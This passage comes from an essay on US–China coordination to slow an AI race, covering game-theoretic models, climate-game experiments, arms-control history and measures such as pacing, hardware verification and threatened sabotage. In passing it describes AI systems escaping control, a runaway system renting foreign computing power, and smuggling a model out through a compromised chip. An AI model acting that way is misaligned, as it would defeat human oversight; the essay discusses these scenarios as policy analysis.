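Tan attributes his disagreement with Abraham and colleagues to the stage of the race each models. Their model describes countries deciding whether to accelerate, while his describes a race already under way, in which each state takes its opponent's acceleration for granted. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms may already be racing and can still slow down, so being in a race doesn't by itself make restraint irrational.

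In the last column of the table, the entry for Fudenberg and Koh describes a higher hazard rather than a larger disaster, because they fix the size of the disaster at the loss of all future profits.

| Model | What happens if I wait? | Does my speed change the risk? | Can rivals respond? | What does a larger catastrophe do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues (RAND) | I am less likely to come first if my rival accelerates | Only if my rival keeps to the baseline pace | No, each country chooses once | Turns a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, but does not stop a country racing against a racing rival |
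| Roussel and colleagues | A racing rival will probably win, but I may still win safely | Yes, if I might win | No, each state chooses once | Makes a joint pause stable, and eventually makes pausing alone worthwhile |
| Tan | My rival deploys, and I share any disaster | No, if both systems are equally safe | No, the first deployment ends the game | Leaves the choice to lead unchanged, or hastens it if each state thinks its own system safer |
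| Fudenberg and Koh | My rival catches up, then paces with me or races past | Yes, if I am ahead; if we are level, only if my rival slows too | Yes, once they can see what I have done | A higher hazard first makes pacing possible, then rules out the racing strategy |

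## What experiments and earlier global dangers show

In models of an AI race, governments and companies work out their payoffs correctly and act on them. Researchers have tested how real people behave in a *collective-risk game*, where everyone in a group may lose money unless the group pays enough to prevent it.

Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) describe the standard version in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. Each group of six students had ten rounds to collect €120. Each student started with €40 and paid in €0, €2 or €4 per round. If the group reached the target, the researchers spent the money on a newspaper advertisement about climate change, and the students kept whatever they had not paid in. If the group fell short, the chance of losing all the money they had left was 90 percent for ten groups, 50 percent for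 another ten and 10 percent for the last ten.

| Chance of loss if the group falls short | A player expects, if everyone pays €20 | A player expects, if nobody pays | Groups that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

When the risk of loss was 10 percent, players would have had to give up €20 to avoid an average loss of €4, so those groups were not being reckless. At 50 percent, players had nothing to gain on average by contributing. The result at 90 percent is more worrying. Every player could have ended up with €20 instead of an average of €4, and nobody profited from anyone else's loss. Half the groups still failed, though mostly by a small margin.

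AI researchers' median estimates of the probability of extinction or a similar disaster are 5 to 10 percent, close to the lowest risk in the game. But governments need not behave like the groups that faced that risk. Those players had to give up half their money to protect the other half. A state that weighs extinction against a few years of slower growth has far more to protect relative to what it would give up.

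### Not knowing where disaster begins

Milinski's players knew that €120 would make them safe. Barrett argues in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that when countries know such a threshold and the stakes are high enough, "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe". A country that did slightly less than its share would bring the catastrophe on everyone, including itself.

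*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) found that groups cooperated well when they knew where the threshold was, even if they were unsure how much they would lose by crossing it, but that cooperation collapsed when the threshold's location was unknown.

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) put 500 students into groups of ten to find out how much uncertainty people could tolerate. Each player could contribute up to ten poker chips that cost €0.10 each and up to ten more that cost €1 each. Each contributed chip earned every member of the group €0.05. If the group contributed fewer chips than the threshold, each player lost €15. Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips. The others knew only that every value in a certain range was equally likely, and a computerised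 wheel picked the threshold after they had contributed.

| Threshold, in chips | What one more chip saves its giver, on average | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 if it is the last chip needed | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

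The second column, calculated from the rules, explains the collapse. An expensive chip really costs its giver €0.95, because €0.05 comes back. If the range is ten chips wide, one more chip lowers the risk by a tenth and saves the giver an average of €1.50, so it is worth buying. If the range is twenty chips wide, it saves only €0.75, and a selfish player keeps the money. The dividing line is a range of

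€15 ÷ €0.95 ≈ 15.8 chips.

Players inside that line are in a coordination game like the trust dilemma, while those outside it are in a prisoner's dilemma. The behaviour matched the theory closely, although players outside the line gave more than the predicted zero, which was easy because the chips were cheap.

Uncertainty about the size of the loss does not have this effect. If players think they are equally likely to lose €10 or €20, the average loss is still €15, and a chip is worth as much as before.

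Nobody knows the threshold of capability at which developers would lose control of an AI system. Climate negotiators can at least measure the temperature, but a test score in mathematics or programming does not measure how close a system is to escaping control. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model pace themselves along a safety line that both can see. Real companies would have to guess where the line is, without knowing how likely each possible position is. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, every group that knew the threshold succeeded, and uncertainty did the most damage when players did not know how likely each possible threshold was.

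Countries could still cooperate on AI, because people can tolerate a wider range of uncertainty about the threshold when they expect to lose more. By Barrett and Dannenberg's formula, a loss of €150 instead of €15 would let players cooperate over a range of 158 chips. Even the groups whose threshold lay between 100 and 200 chips would then have had a selfish reason to contribute. A government could therefore rationally hold back with only a vague idea of where the danger began, if it considered an AI catastrophe many times worse than what it would give up. Uncertainty about the size of the loss doesn't hurt cooperation as long as the average expected loss stays the same. But a government that doubts there would be a catastrophe at all expects to lose less, which narrows the range.

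AI risk may also lack a sharp threshold, so that each bit of added caution makes disaster slightly less likely. Hagel, Abou Chakra and colleagues (2016), in *Which risk scenarios can drive the emergence of costly cooperation?*, found that the way risk falls as contributions rise strongly affects whether a group can cooperate. In Barrett and Dannenberg's widest range, the first hundred chips did nothing to reduce the risk. If caution about AI instead reduces risk gradually from the start, partial restraint would help even when full cooperation fails.

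### A warning halfway through

Scientists might locate the threshold more precisely as they get closer to it. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) tested whether this information would come in time to help groups avoid a loss. Groups of six at an Australian university played ten rounds, with $40 per player. If a group's total contributions fell short of the threshold, its members stood to lose 90 percent of their remaining money. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The others initially knew only that it was between $0 and $240. At the start of round six, the researchers narrowed this range for some of the uncertain groups without advance notice.

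| What players knew | Average contributed | Groups that gave at least $120 |
|---|---|---|
| $120 throughout | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 30% |
| Narrowed to $84 to $156 | $109 | 40% |
| Narrowed to $108 to $132 | $124 | 70% |

A vague warning had little effect, but a precise one sharply raised contributions in the second half of the game, so a group that starts badly can recover. To be completely safe, however, a group had to contribute $132, or $22 per player, and only 20 percent of the groups given the precise warning did so. With ten groups in each condition, the rise from 30 to 70 percent could also be due to chance.

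The attack on Hugging Face was a vague warning by this standard, because it provided no estimate of how much more capable AI agents would have to become before people could no longer stop them. But Hurlstone and colleagues note earlier evidence that people facing an uncertain threshold cooperate more than people facing none, so even a vague warning may be better than no warning.

### Talking, inequality and punishment

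Non-binding promises help. *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues, 2011) used Milinski's game with a 50 percent chance of loss, but a computer made everyone's choices for the first three rounds. In the equal groups, it paid in €2 a round for each player. In the unequal groups, it paid in €4 a round for each of three "poor" players and nothing for three "rich" ones. In some groups, players could announce on two occasions how much they intended to give.

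| | No announcements | Announcements |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal players** | 5 of 10 succeeded | 7 of 10 succeeded |
| **Unequal players** | 2 of 10 succeeded | 6 of 10 succeeded |

Five of the ten equal groups succeeded without talking, compared with one of Milinski's ten at the same risk. A likely reason is that the computer had already paid in €6 of each player's money. After that, sharing the remaining cost equally left each player with €20, while paying nothing more left an average of €17.

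Cooperation was harder in the unequal groups because the poor players had no selfish reason to help unless the rich paid more. If everyone paid the same amount from then on, a rich player would finish with €26, compared with an expected €20 if nobody paid any more, but a poor player could expect €14 either way. In successful groups the rich usually did pay more, and they started early. They gave an average of €3.17 in the first round in which players could choose their contributions, compared with €2.06 in groups that failed. Ninety percent of the poor thought the rich should pay more, but only 62 percent of the rich agreed.

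The state that is behind in an AI race resembles a poor player in Tavoni and colleagues' game. An equal pause may offer it little, and the leader may have to make the first concession. But giving up part of its lead might make the leader vulnerable to its rival, a risk that rich players in the game did not face when they paid more.

In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, messages between players improved results even in culturally mixed groups, but genuine free riders ignored them. Punishment can influence such players. In *Sanctions and international interaction improve cooperation to avert climate change*, Grimalda, Belianin and colleagues (2022) had German and Russian students play in groups of six, where each contribution made a collective loss slightly less likely. In some groups, players could spend their own money to fine others, much as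 tariffs also cost the country that imposes them.

Purely selfish players would have contributed nothing and fined nobody, but the groups gave enough, on average, for a 70 percent chance of avoiding the loss. When fines were available, 86 percent of groups gave more than would have maximised their combined expected earnings, compared with 34 percent without fines. In single-country groups, fines clearly helped the Germans, but the improvement among the Russians could have been due to chance. In mixed groups with fines, the less cooperative players rose towards the level of the more cooperative ones, whether or not they knew they were playing with foreigners.

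### What the laboratory leaves out

The players were mostly students risking at most a few dozen euros, and they had no armies, voters or secret laboratories. Each player could see exactly what the others had paid.

Governments also act through leaders, who may behave differently from the people they represent. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues (2016) let players elect someone to play for them. Players tended to choose selfish representatives, who contributed little and relied on fairer players to make up the difference. This can work when someone is willing to cover the shortfall, but two extortionate governments might each wait for the other to contribute.

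The most serious omission is the prize for winning. A player who contributed nothing kept a few more euros but gained no power over the others. In Roussel and colleagues' terms, the winner's advantage, W, was zero. If each chip that Barrett and Dannenberg's players withheld had also earned them a €1 prize for being ahead, giving a chip would have cost €1.95, and the widest tolerable range would have fallen from 15.8 chips to 7.7. The groups with a range of 145 to 155 chips, four of which succeeded, would then have been in a prisoner's dilemma, because their range was 10 chips wide.

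Contributions also added up in these games, so generous players could compensate for selfish ones. If a single developer can cause a loss of control, its rivals' caution may not prevent it. On the other hand, an AI race has only a few leading developers, and governments can negotiate for years and impose much heavier penalties than a student can. The experiments are good evidence that a shared loss does not produce cooperation by itself, even among people with no quarrel. They are much weaker evidence of how often the United States and China would succeed in cooperating. Past dangers involved actual rival governments, but there are too few cases to estimate a success rate as one can with laboratory groups.

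### Nuclear weapons

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan for nuclear weapons to the United Nations. An international authority would control every dangerous stage of nuclear production, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States, the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first and refused to give up its veto. The plan failed, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

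In 1946, many scientists and officials already believed that an arms race could ruin both countries, but the danger was not yet shared. American bombs could destroy Moscow, but the Soviet Union could not do the same to New York. Stalin's government was being asked to stop while it was behind and trust the United States to disarm later. The laggard in Roussel and colleagues' work is least willing to accept a pause when it is in this position.

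In July 1955, when both superpowers had hydrogen bombs or were about to have them, Bertrand Russell published a manifesto that Albert Einstein had signed shortly before his death. The eleven signatories warned that a war with such weapons might end the human race, and urged governments to settle disputes peacefully. This led to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides met privately. The manifesto did not stop the arms race, and the number of nuclear warheads in the world rose from fewer than 3,000 in 1955 to about 70,000 in 1986.

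Governments could believe the warning and still build more nuclear weapons, because they thought the weapons prevented war. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) treats this as an example of how states adopt a dangerous technology and then cannot give it up. Relying on nuclear weapons risks catastrophe in the long run but seems to make trouble less frequent in the meantime. Powerful AI could become entrenched in the same way if armies came to depend on it for defence.

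In 1983, Carl Sagan and four colleagues calculated that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to cause a "nuclear winter". An attacker might then starve even if its first strike left the enemy unable to fire back, so the danger was shared more fully than under the threat of retaliation alone. Sagan suggested that the threshold for nuclear winter was roughly 500 to 2,000 warheads. Other scientists soon predicted milder cooling, and the dispute over the threshold has never fully ended. The exact number made little practical difference at the time, because the superpowers would have had to scrap well over 90 percent of their warheads to get below it.

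Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met in Geneva in November 1985 and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Two years later they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which abolished a whole class of missiles, and both countries went on to cut their arsenals deeply. Gorbachev later said that the research on nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act, but it was not the only reason, since his failing economy could not afford an arms race. The two countries had already shared a fear of nuclear war for thirty years. In the 1980s, the changes were mainly in what each leader wanted and what he expected from the other.

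### The ozone layer

Protecting the ozone layer is the best example of successful cooperation. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985. Twenty-four countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before researchers had firmly established that CFCs were causing the hole. Every member of the United Nations has since joined.

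More ultraviolet light would have meant more skin cancer and damaged crops in much of the world. The harm would have grown gradually, so countries did not need a known threshold to act. Cutting CFCs was also cheap. American officials estimated that the United States, the most important country, would gain from cutting them even if it acted alone, and DuPont, the largest producer, expected to sell the replacements.

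Other countries had more reason to hold back, and the Protocol dealt with them partly by banning trade in CFCs between members and non-members. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, describe the result as a tipping point. Suppose a country has twenty equal trading partners, its trade with each is worth 1 unit, and staying outside the agreement saves it 4 units. If k partners have joined, joining gains it k units of trade and loses it 20 − k. It should join when

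k − (20 − k) > 4,

which means once thirteen partners have joined. Below that number, each country prefers to stay out, and above it each prefers to get in. The Protocol therefore took effect only after enough countries had ratified it, so no country had to join early and suffer alone. It also gave poorer countries an extra ten years, and a fund set up in 1990 helped to pay their costs. China and India joined soon afterwards.

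Linking trade to cooperation on a common danger is still risky. In Barrett and Dannenberg's laboratory experiment, players tried to make the link less often when it required a large enough majority than when they could impose it on their own. But with the majority requirement, they coordinated more reliably and did better overall.

AI has no obvious equivalent of the cheap gases that replaced CFCs. Narrow systems that do one job well could substitute for superintelligence in medicine or engineering, but not for a state that wants military dominance, which no country sought from CFCs. The ozone case is therefore an encouraging example of how to bring in reluctant countries outside the race, but we can learn little from it about how to restrain the two leaders.

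### Climate change

Nearly all governments have agreed, by joining a 1992 treaty, that they should prevent dangerous climate change. They have disagreed mostly about who should pay. Everyone shares some of the harm, but poor countries in hot places will suffer much more than rich countries in cool ones. The countries that have burned the most fossil fuel are often among the safer ones.

The threshold is also uncertain. Hurlstone and colleagues recount that governments agreed on a limit of 2°C in Copenhagen in 2009 and were discussing 1.5°C a year later. Scientists have estimated that the concentration of carbon dioxide that would endanger the polar ice sheets is between 350 and 550 parts per million, and the world has already passed the lower figure. Barrett and Dannenberg predict from their experiments that countries facing such a wide range of possible thresholds will propose too little,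 pledge less and do less than they pledged.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each country choose its own target and does not penalize those that miss it. The first round of pledges fell well short of what was needed to meet the agreed limits on warming. The United States left in 2020, rejoined the next year and announced a second withdrawal in January 2025. Cheap solar panels and batteries have since made it easier to cut emissions, and they may help more than appeals to a common danger have.

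Climate change shows that governments can accept that a risk is real and still not cooperate enough to address it. They have accepted the risk of climate change for more than thirty years. Cooperation on AI may be easier in one respect, since a small number of companies build the most advanced systems while billions of people burn fossil fuels. It is harder in another, because a country that keeps advancing its AI while others hold back could gain the power to dominate them, which no country gains by cutting its emissions slowly.

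### Why great powers resist acting for humanity

Nathan Sears, a political scientist, tried to explain why states so often fail to act on threats to everyone. He used the idea of *securitization*, in which leaders persuade their audience that something threatens its survival and so justifies extraordinary measures. *Macrosecuritization* means doing this on behalf of a much larger group, such as all of humanity. The memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* reproduces his dissertation's argument that the great powers decide whether anyone declares an emergency for humanity and acts on it, because no world government can. Extraordinary action is possible when these powers agree, but it usually fails when they are rivals.

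The same states also create much of the danger. Another tribute, *Nathan Sears*, recounts that Sears asked which countries had the material capacity to destroy humanity and answered the United States, Russia and China. Each would have to limit its most powerful weapons to protect everyone, but each has officials whose job is to prevent such limits while a rival remains armed.

Later writers largely share his pessimism. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, conclude that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has succeeded. They think policy makers tend to "eternalize" such threats, treating them as a permanent condition of international life. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, argues that rival powers' ideas about national security have made deterrence look reasonable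 and crowded out concern for the survival of humanity. He thinks progress requires better relations between the great powers.

Sears's explanation fits the Baruch Plan, which failed as the Cold War was beginning. It also fits the ozone layer, where the great powers had little to fight over. But the theory needs a way to identify rivalry before the outcome is known. If the only sign of consensus is that the great powers acted together, consensus cannot explain why they did. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) ask instead whether a policy of protecting humanity would protect it or would spread the power of those who claim to speak for it.

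The history of arms control is the best evidence against a strong version of Sears's view. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1972, while backing opposite sides in Vietnam, they agreed to limit missile defences and freeze the number of long-range missile launchers. Neither country intended to end the rivalry. They also did not have to put humanity above national security, because each agreement made them safer or saved them money, and left both able to retaliate.

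By that standard, the United States and China could reach an AI agreement without claiming to speak for all of humanity. Nuclear arms control shows that enemies can agree on terms that suit them both, though those terms tend to be modest. For decades the agreements slowed or redirected the arms race but left each side able to destroy the other.

One side could still cheat on a ban even when both had good reason to fear the weapon. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979, an accidental release of anthrax from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed at least 64 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and the convention had no inspectors to check.

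## Which kinds of coordination the argument supports

A government that is convinced losing control of AI would be catastrophic for everyone may still not know what to ask of its rivals. It could ask them to report accidents, slow down or stop. It could also try to get far ahead of them and finish the work carefully by itself. Which option makes sense depends largely on whether one careless developer could cause a catastrophe even if all the others were careful.

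*Public goods* benefit everyone, including people who did not help provide them. In 1983, the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that people's efforts to provide them combine in different ways. If each farmer on a low island builds the sea wall in front of his own land, the water comes in over the lowest stretch, so everyone's safety depends on the weakest link. If several batteries fire at one incoming missile, only the best shot matters. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), Barrett sorted global problems in a similar way. Every country had to get rid of smallpox, because the disease could have spread again from any country that still had it. A single country could deflect an asteroid for the whole world. Climate change depends on all countries' total emissions.

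AI safety doesn't fit neatly into any one of these classes. Suppose three developers each deploy a system that could cause a global disaster, and the systems' probabilities of being safe, q, are 0.95, 0.9 and 0.6. If the failures are independent, the chance of avoiding disaster is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.6, or about 51 percent. The table shows how improvements would change that chance.

| Improvement | Chance of avoiding disaster |
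|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| The safest developer makes its system perfectly safe | 54% |
| The least safe developer raises its q to 0.9 | 77% |
| All three adopt a discovery that halves the risk of failure | 74% |
| Only the two safer developers adopt it | 56% |

One laboratory's safety discovery can help everyone, just as one country could protect everyone by deflecting an asteroid, but most of the benefit comes when the least careful developer adopts it. The gradual loss of human influence depends more on everyone's combined effort, because each employer that automates work adds a little to the problem.

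Hirshleifer expected people to do fairly well at providing goods that depend on the weakest link, because a farmer who lets his wall fall below his neighbours' saves money but gets flooded. But a developer that neglects safety may win the race, so it has a reason to be the weakest link. Rich countries helped to pay for smallpox vaccination in poor ones, and the same approach could help a developer that lacks money or skill, but it would do little about one that neglects safety on purpose.

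The measures below run roughly from the least demanding to the most.

| Measure | What someone has to check | What a cheat gains |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of incidents | Whose system caused the harm | Avoids blame and hides its abilities |
| Shared testing and research | Whether the tested system is the one in use | Other people's results for nothing |
| Pacing | Training runs and unreleased systems | A hidden lead |
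| Sharing the gains | Payments and access | The whole prize |
| Moratorium | Chips, data centres and research | A race with no competitors |
| Threatened sabotage | How close a rival is to success | Success before anyone can strike |

### Notice of incidents

Two states can agree to report accidents without agreeing on the chance of extinction. Each only has to believe that an accident in the other could harm it. *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, which the writer of the newsletter Sinocism drafted with an AI model, relies on this narrower belief. It recommends that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents as part of a permanent dialogue on dangers that neither can keep out alone.

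Nuclear power offers a precedent for early notice of accidents. In April 1986, workers at a Swedish power station detected fallout from Chernobyl before the Soviet government had announced the accident. By September, governments had adopted a convention on giving early notice of such accidents. A runaway AI system would leave no fallout to detect, but it might rent computers in a second country. That country's government could close the accounts within hours if somebody told it which ones.

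The developer may not know what its system has done, or may prefer to say nothing, as the Soviet government did about Sverdlovsk. A detailed report would also show a rival how advanced the developer's research was, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model that knowledge can make a race more dangerous. States could reduce this risk by reporting only what the recipient needs to defend itself. If an accident is irreversible, though, any notification comes too late.

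### Shared testing and safety research

Sharing safety research makes sense for a state that fears its rival's mistakes and thinks the research will do little to help that rival win. Free riding is less of a problem here than usual, because a rival that adopts a safety method and shares nothing in return still becomes less likely to cause a disaster.

A method for making AI systems obey their operators also makes them more useful as weapons. Tests can pose a similar problem, since a test of whether a model can help someone make a virus may teach its readers how to make one. A test of whether a model tries to escape reveals much less, so states could begin with tests of that kind, though a developer could still submit a safer model than the one it uses.

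Research may also go unfunded. If a discovery would cost 10 and be worth 6 to each of two states, neither will pay for it alone, although it is worth 12 to them together. An agreement to split the cost solves this without restricting either side's AI programme. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues favour developing verification technology early for a related reason. Governments may never need it, but if they want an agreement with someone they distrust, they won't be able to develop it in a month.

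### Pacing with transparency

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress deliberately, according to Fortune (2026), and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They did not call for a stop or a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They appealed to a government on the familiar grounds that no company can risk slowing down alone, as summarised in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

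In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the sort of access its employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law forbids such agreements. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they could verify compliance. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

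Pacing is worthwhile only if the parties believe they can use the extra time. Amodei thinks they could not have done so in 2023, when studying the dangers of AI agents was like learning human psychology from bacteria. He thinks current models are informative enough that a year or two of extra alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

The parties also have to agree on what they are slowing. Amodei worries most about *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build more capable successors, and would like to limit its speed. In *Who gets to set AI's speed?* (The New Indian Express), the policy specialist Aditya Sinha objects that Amodei's model for this, the Cold War limits on missiles, worked because satellites could count missiles, whereas a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks from outside like one answering users' questions. Sinha notes that the 1963 test ban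 left out underground explosions because other countries could not reliably detect them from a distance.

Evaluators therefore need to work on site, where they could check a company's actual training and safeguards against its promises, because promises about research are easy to break. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention a report that OpenAI failed to keep its commitment to give 20 percent of its secured computing power to its superintelligence control team, which it disbanded in 2024.

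But an inspector invited by the company, which can redact some of the findings, is in a weaker position than a bank examiner employed by the state. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that the companies have given evaluators less access than they promised, because they also have trade secrets to protect. He adds that a company could write one risk report to satisfy the law and keep another for its own use. As in the model of pacing discussed earlier, cheating can be worthwhile if the lead stays hidden for long enough.

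Fist and colleagues would base pacing on a danger threshold instead of on speed. Once automated AI research passed the agreed threshold, governments would reward companies for moving resources out of the riskiest work and into making automation safer or spreading existing AI more quickly. This would preserve many of the benefits that a general slowdown would postpone. Someone would still have to decide where the danger begins. Fist and colleagues are also unsure whether pacing would do more good than harm.

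Other critics suspect the leading companies' motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that an unregulated race is dangerous but points out that Anthropic is winning it while preparing to sell shares to the public. If models of a certain ability needed a certificate, companies that had already passed would have an advantage over the rest. A $50 million inspection would be prohibitive for a start-up with $100 million but a small expense for a company that spends $50 billion a year. Governments could pay for the inspections or exempt small developers, but a catastrophe could then come from an exempt developer with a powerful system. State-funded public inspectors who apply the same test to everyone seem the better answer.

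The same objection is stronger between countries. Amodei wants to keep advanced chips away from China while seeking its cooperation. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that a Chinese state newspaper called this a plan for containment. *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, by Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026), argues that China will never agree to a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. It also argues that the United States should be ready to use the threat of throttling to get a mutual deal. If they are right, an agreed speed has to leave the country that is behind a way to catch up.

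### Sharing the gains

An agreement to share the prize is meant to make winning less important. In Tan's model, a large enough guaranteed share removes the incentive to deploy a dangerous system first, but only if everyone believes the winner would hand it over.

A promise to share the gains from AI is most credible when the gains are ordinary profits. If a company's AI earns $500 billion a year and other countries own a fifth of its shares, they have a claim to $100 billion that courts can enforce. Nobody could enforce such a claim against a government whose superintelligence had defeated every army. The promise is therefore least credible in the situation that makes states most afraid of losing. Transferring some of the chips or shares in advance would help, because the states that received them would not have to rely entirely on the promise.

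What the parties share also matters. Cheap medicines and tax revenue can go to every country without increasing the danger. A copy of the system itself would protect the follower against domination, but it would also create another owner who might misuse or lose control of it. Money avoids that problem, but a government that fears conquest may not consider it adequate compensation. Sharing looks most promising for countries that have no hope of winning and mainly want the benefits, and for rivals who expect the technology to bring a commercial advantage but not a sudden military one.

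### A verified moratorium

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangers from technology, published an open letter in 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. More than 50,000 people had signed the letter when the AI Safety Newsletter reported on it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute went further that year and drafted an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, roughly a twentieth of common estimates for GPT-4. The coalition would track AI chips to enforce the limit.

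A state should want an agreement not to build superintelligence yet only if it thinks superintelligence is still too dangerous for anyone to build, itself included, and expects to catch anyone who tries. Computing power is the easiest part of AI development to monitor, because very few factories can make advanced chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe how an international body could register those factories, the relevant chips and the data centres that use them. Each chip would carry a tamper-resistant processor that could prove what the chip had been doing. Anyone trying to cheat would then have to compromise the processors or secretly stockpile chips without them.

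Inspectors might take apart one finished device in every thousand. If a cheat has slipped n compromised devices into production, and a detailed examination would expose any of them, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.999^n.

The chance of detection is 63 percent for 1,000 devices and 95 percent for 3,000, but only 1 percent for ten. Sampling is therefore quite good at stopping a secret project that needs thousands of chips and almost useless against small thefts. Small thefts matter because, as Aarne and Petrie note, a thief might need to compromise only one device to smuggle a powerful model out of the system. They would add cameras, foreign staff in the factories and searches by national intelligence agencies, so that a cheat would have to get past several independent checks.

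States would also have to trust the device. Under one proposal, each bloc would make its own processor and the chip would run only when both processors agree, so that neither bloc could hide a back door. This might double the cost of security from 5 to 10 percent of the chip's price, which would be a small expense for a working treaty. The design would still need a casing that both sides trust, and Aarne and Petrie consider physical protection much harder to verify than software.

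If better methods halve the computing needed for a given result every year, then after five years a training run at the legal limit could achieve what takes 32 times as much computing today. Without regular reductions in the limit, a moratorium could gradually fail even if every party obeyed its terms. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft therefore also forbids some research, though research is harder to check than chips. Inspectors can't monitor every researcher, so they would depend on whistleblowers, interviews and the difficulty of keeping a large team quiet.

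Whoever enforced the rules would gain great power. A licence that lets a chip operate can also let someone switch it off, and a bloc that controlled the licences could use them to cripple another country's economy. Requiring both blocs to approve each new rule would prevent this, but either of them could then block an urgent change. How to divide control is a major design question, since permanent domination through an enforcement body is one of the outcomes the agreement is supposed to prevent.

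Delaying AI also leads to deaths it could have prevented. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Suppose AI would otherwise save a million lives a year. Two million more people would then die during a two-year halt. To save as many lives on average, in a world of eight billion people, the halt would have to lower the chance of extinction by only 0.025 percentage points. By this arithmetic, a halt that makes AI safer is easy to justify, but if it ended with the same dangers and a larger stock of chips, those two million people would have died with no reduction in risk.

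In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely. As Mowshowitz observes, the first reason counts only against a pause that leaves someone out. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties. This is a useful question to ask anyone who rejects a moratorium, because the answer would distinguish doubts about verification from a belief that the technology is safe enough to build.

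### Threatened sabotage

States that can't agree might still restrain each other through threats. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect rivals to sabotage any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance, perhaps starting with covert interference in training runs and escalating, if necessary, to attacks on data centres. They call this form of deterrence *mutual assured AI malfunction*, by analogy with mutual assured destruction.

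The threat of sabotage answers one of Tan's points about why nuclear deterrence doesn't carry over to AI. A state can't retaliate after its rival has deployed a superintelligence, but it may be able to wreck the project beforehand. This kind of deterrence requires no treaty or goodwill, but the state has to know how close its rival is to deployment, and the rival has to believe that the state knows.

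Suppose finishing the project is worth 10 to a state, and losing its data centres to sabotage would cost it 6. Let p be the chance that its rivals find the project and stop it. The state gives up if

10 × (1 − p) < 6p,

or p > 0.625. If finishing is worth 100, p has to exceed 0.94. The more decisive people think superintelligence would be, the more reason rivals have to sabotage a project and the harder it is to deter the project in the first place. A state that expects attacks can also bury or disperse its computers, which lowers p and may persuade its rivals to strike early.

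Sabotage could start the war it is meant to prevent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think preventive war is particularly plausible when a state cannot credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate others. If there were a public limit, such as a ban on training above a certain size, each side would at least know what would provoke an attack. Deterrence would then support an agreement rather than replace it. But threats would not prevent an accident in a project that both sides tolerate.

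### The case for a safe lead

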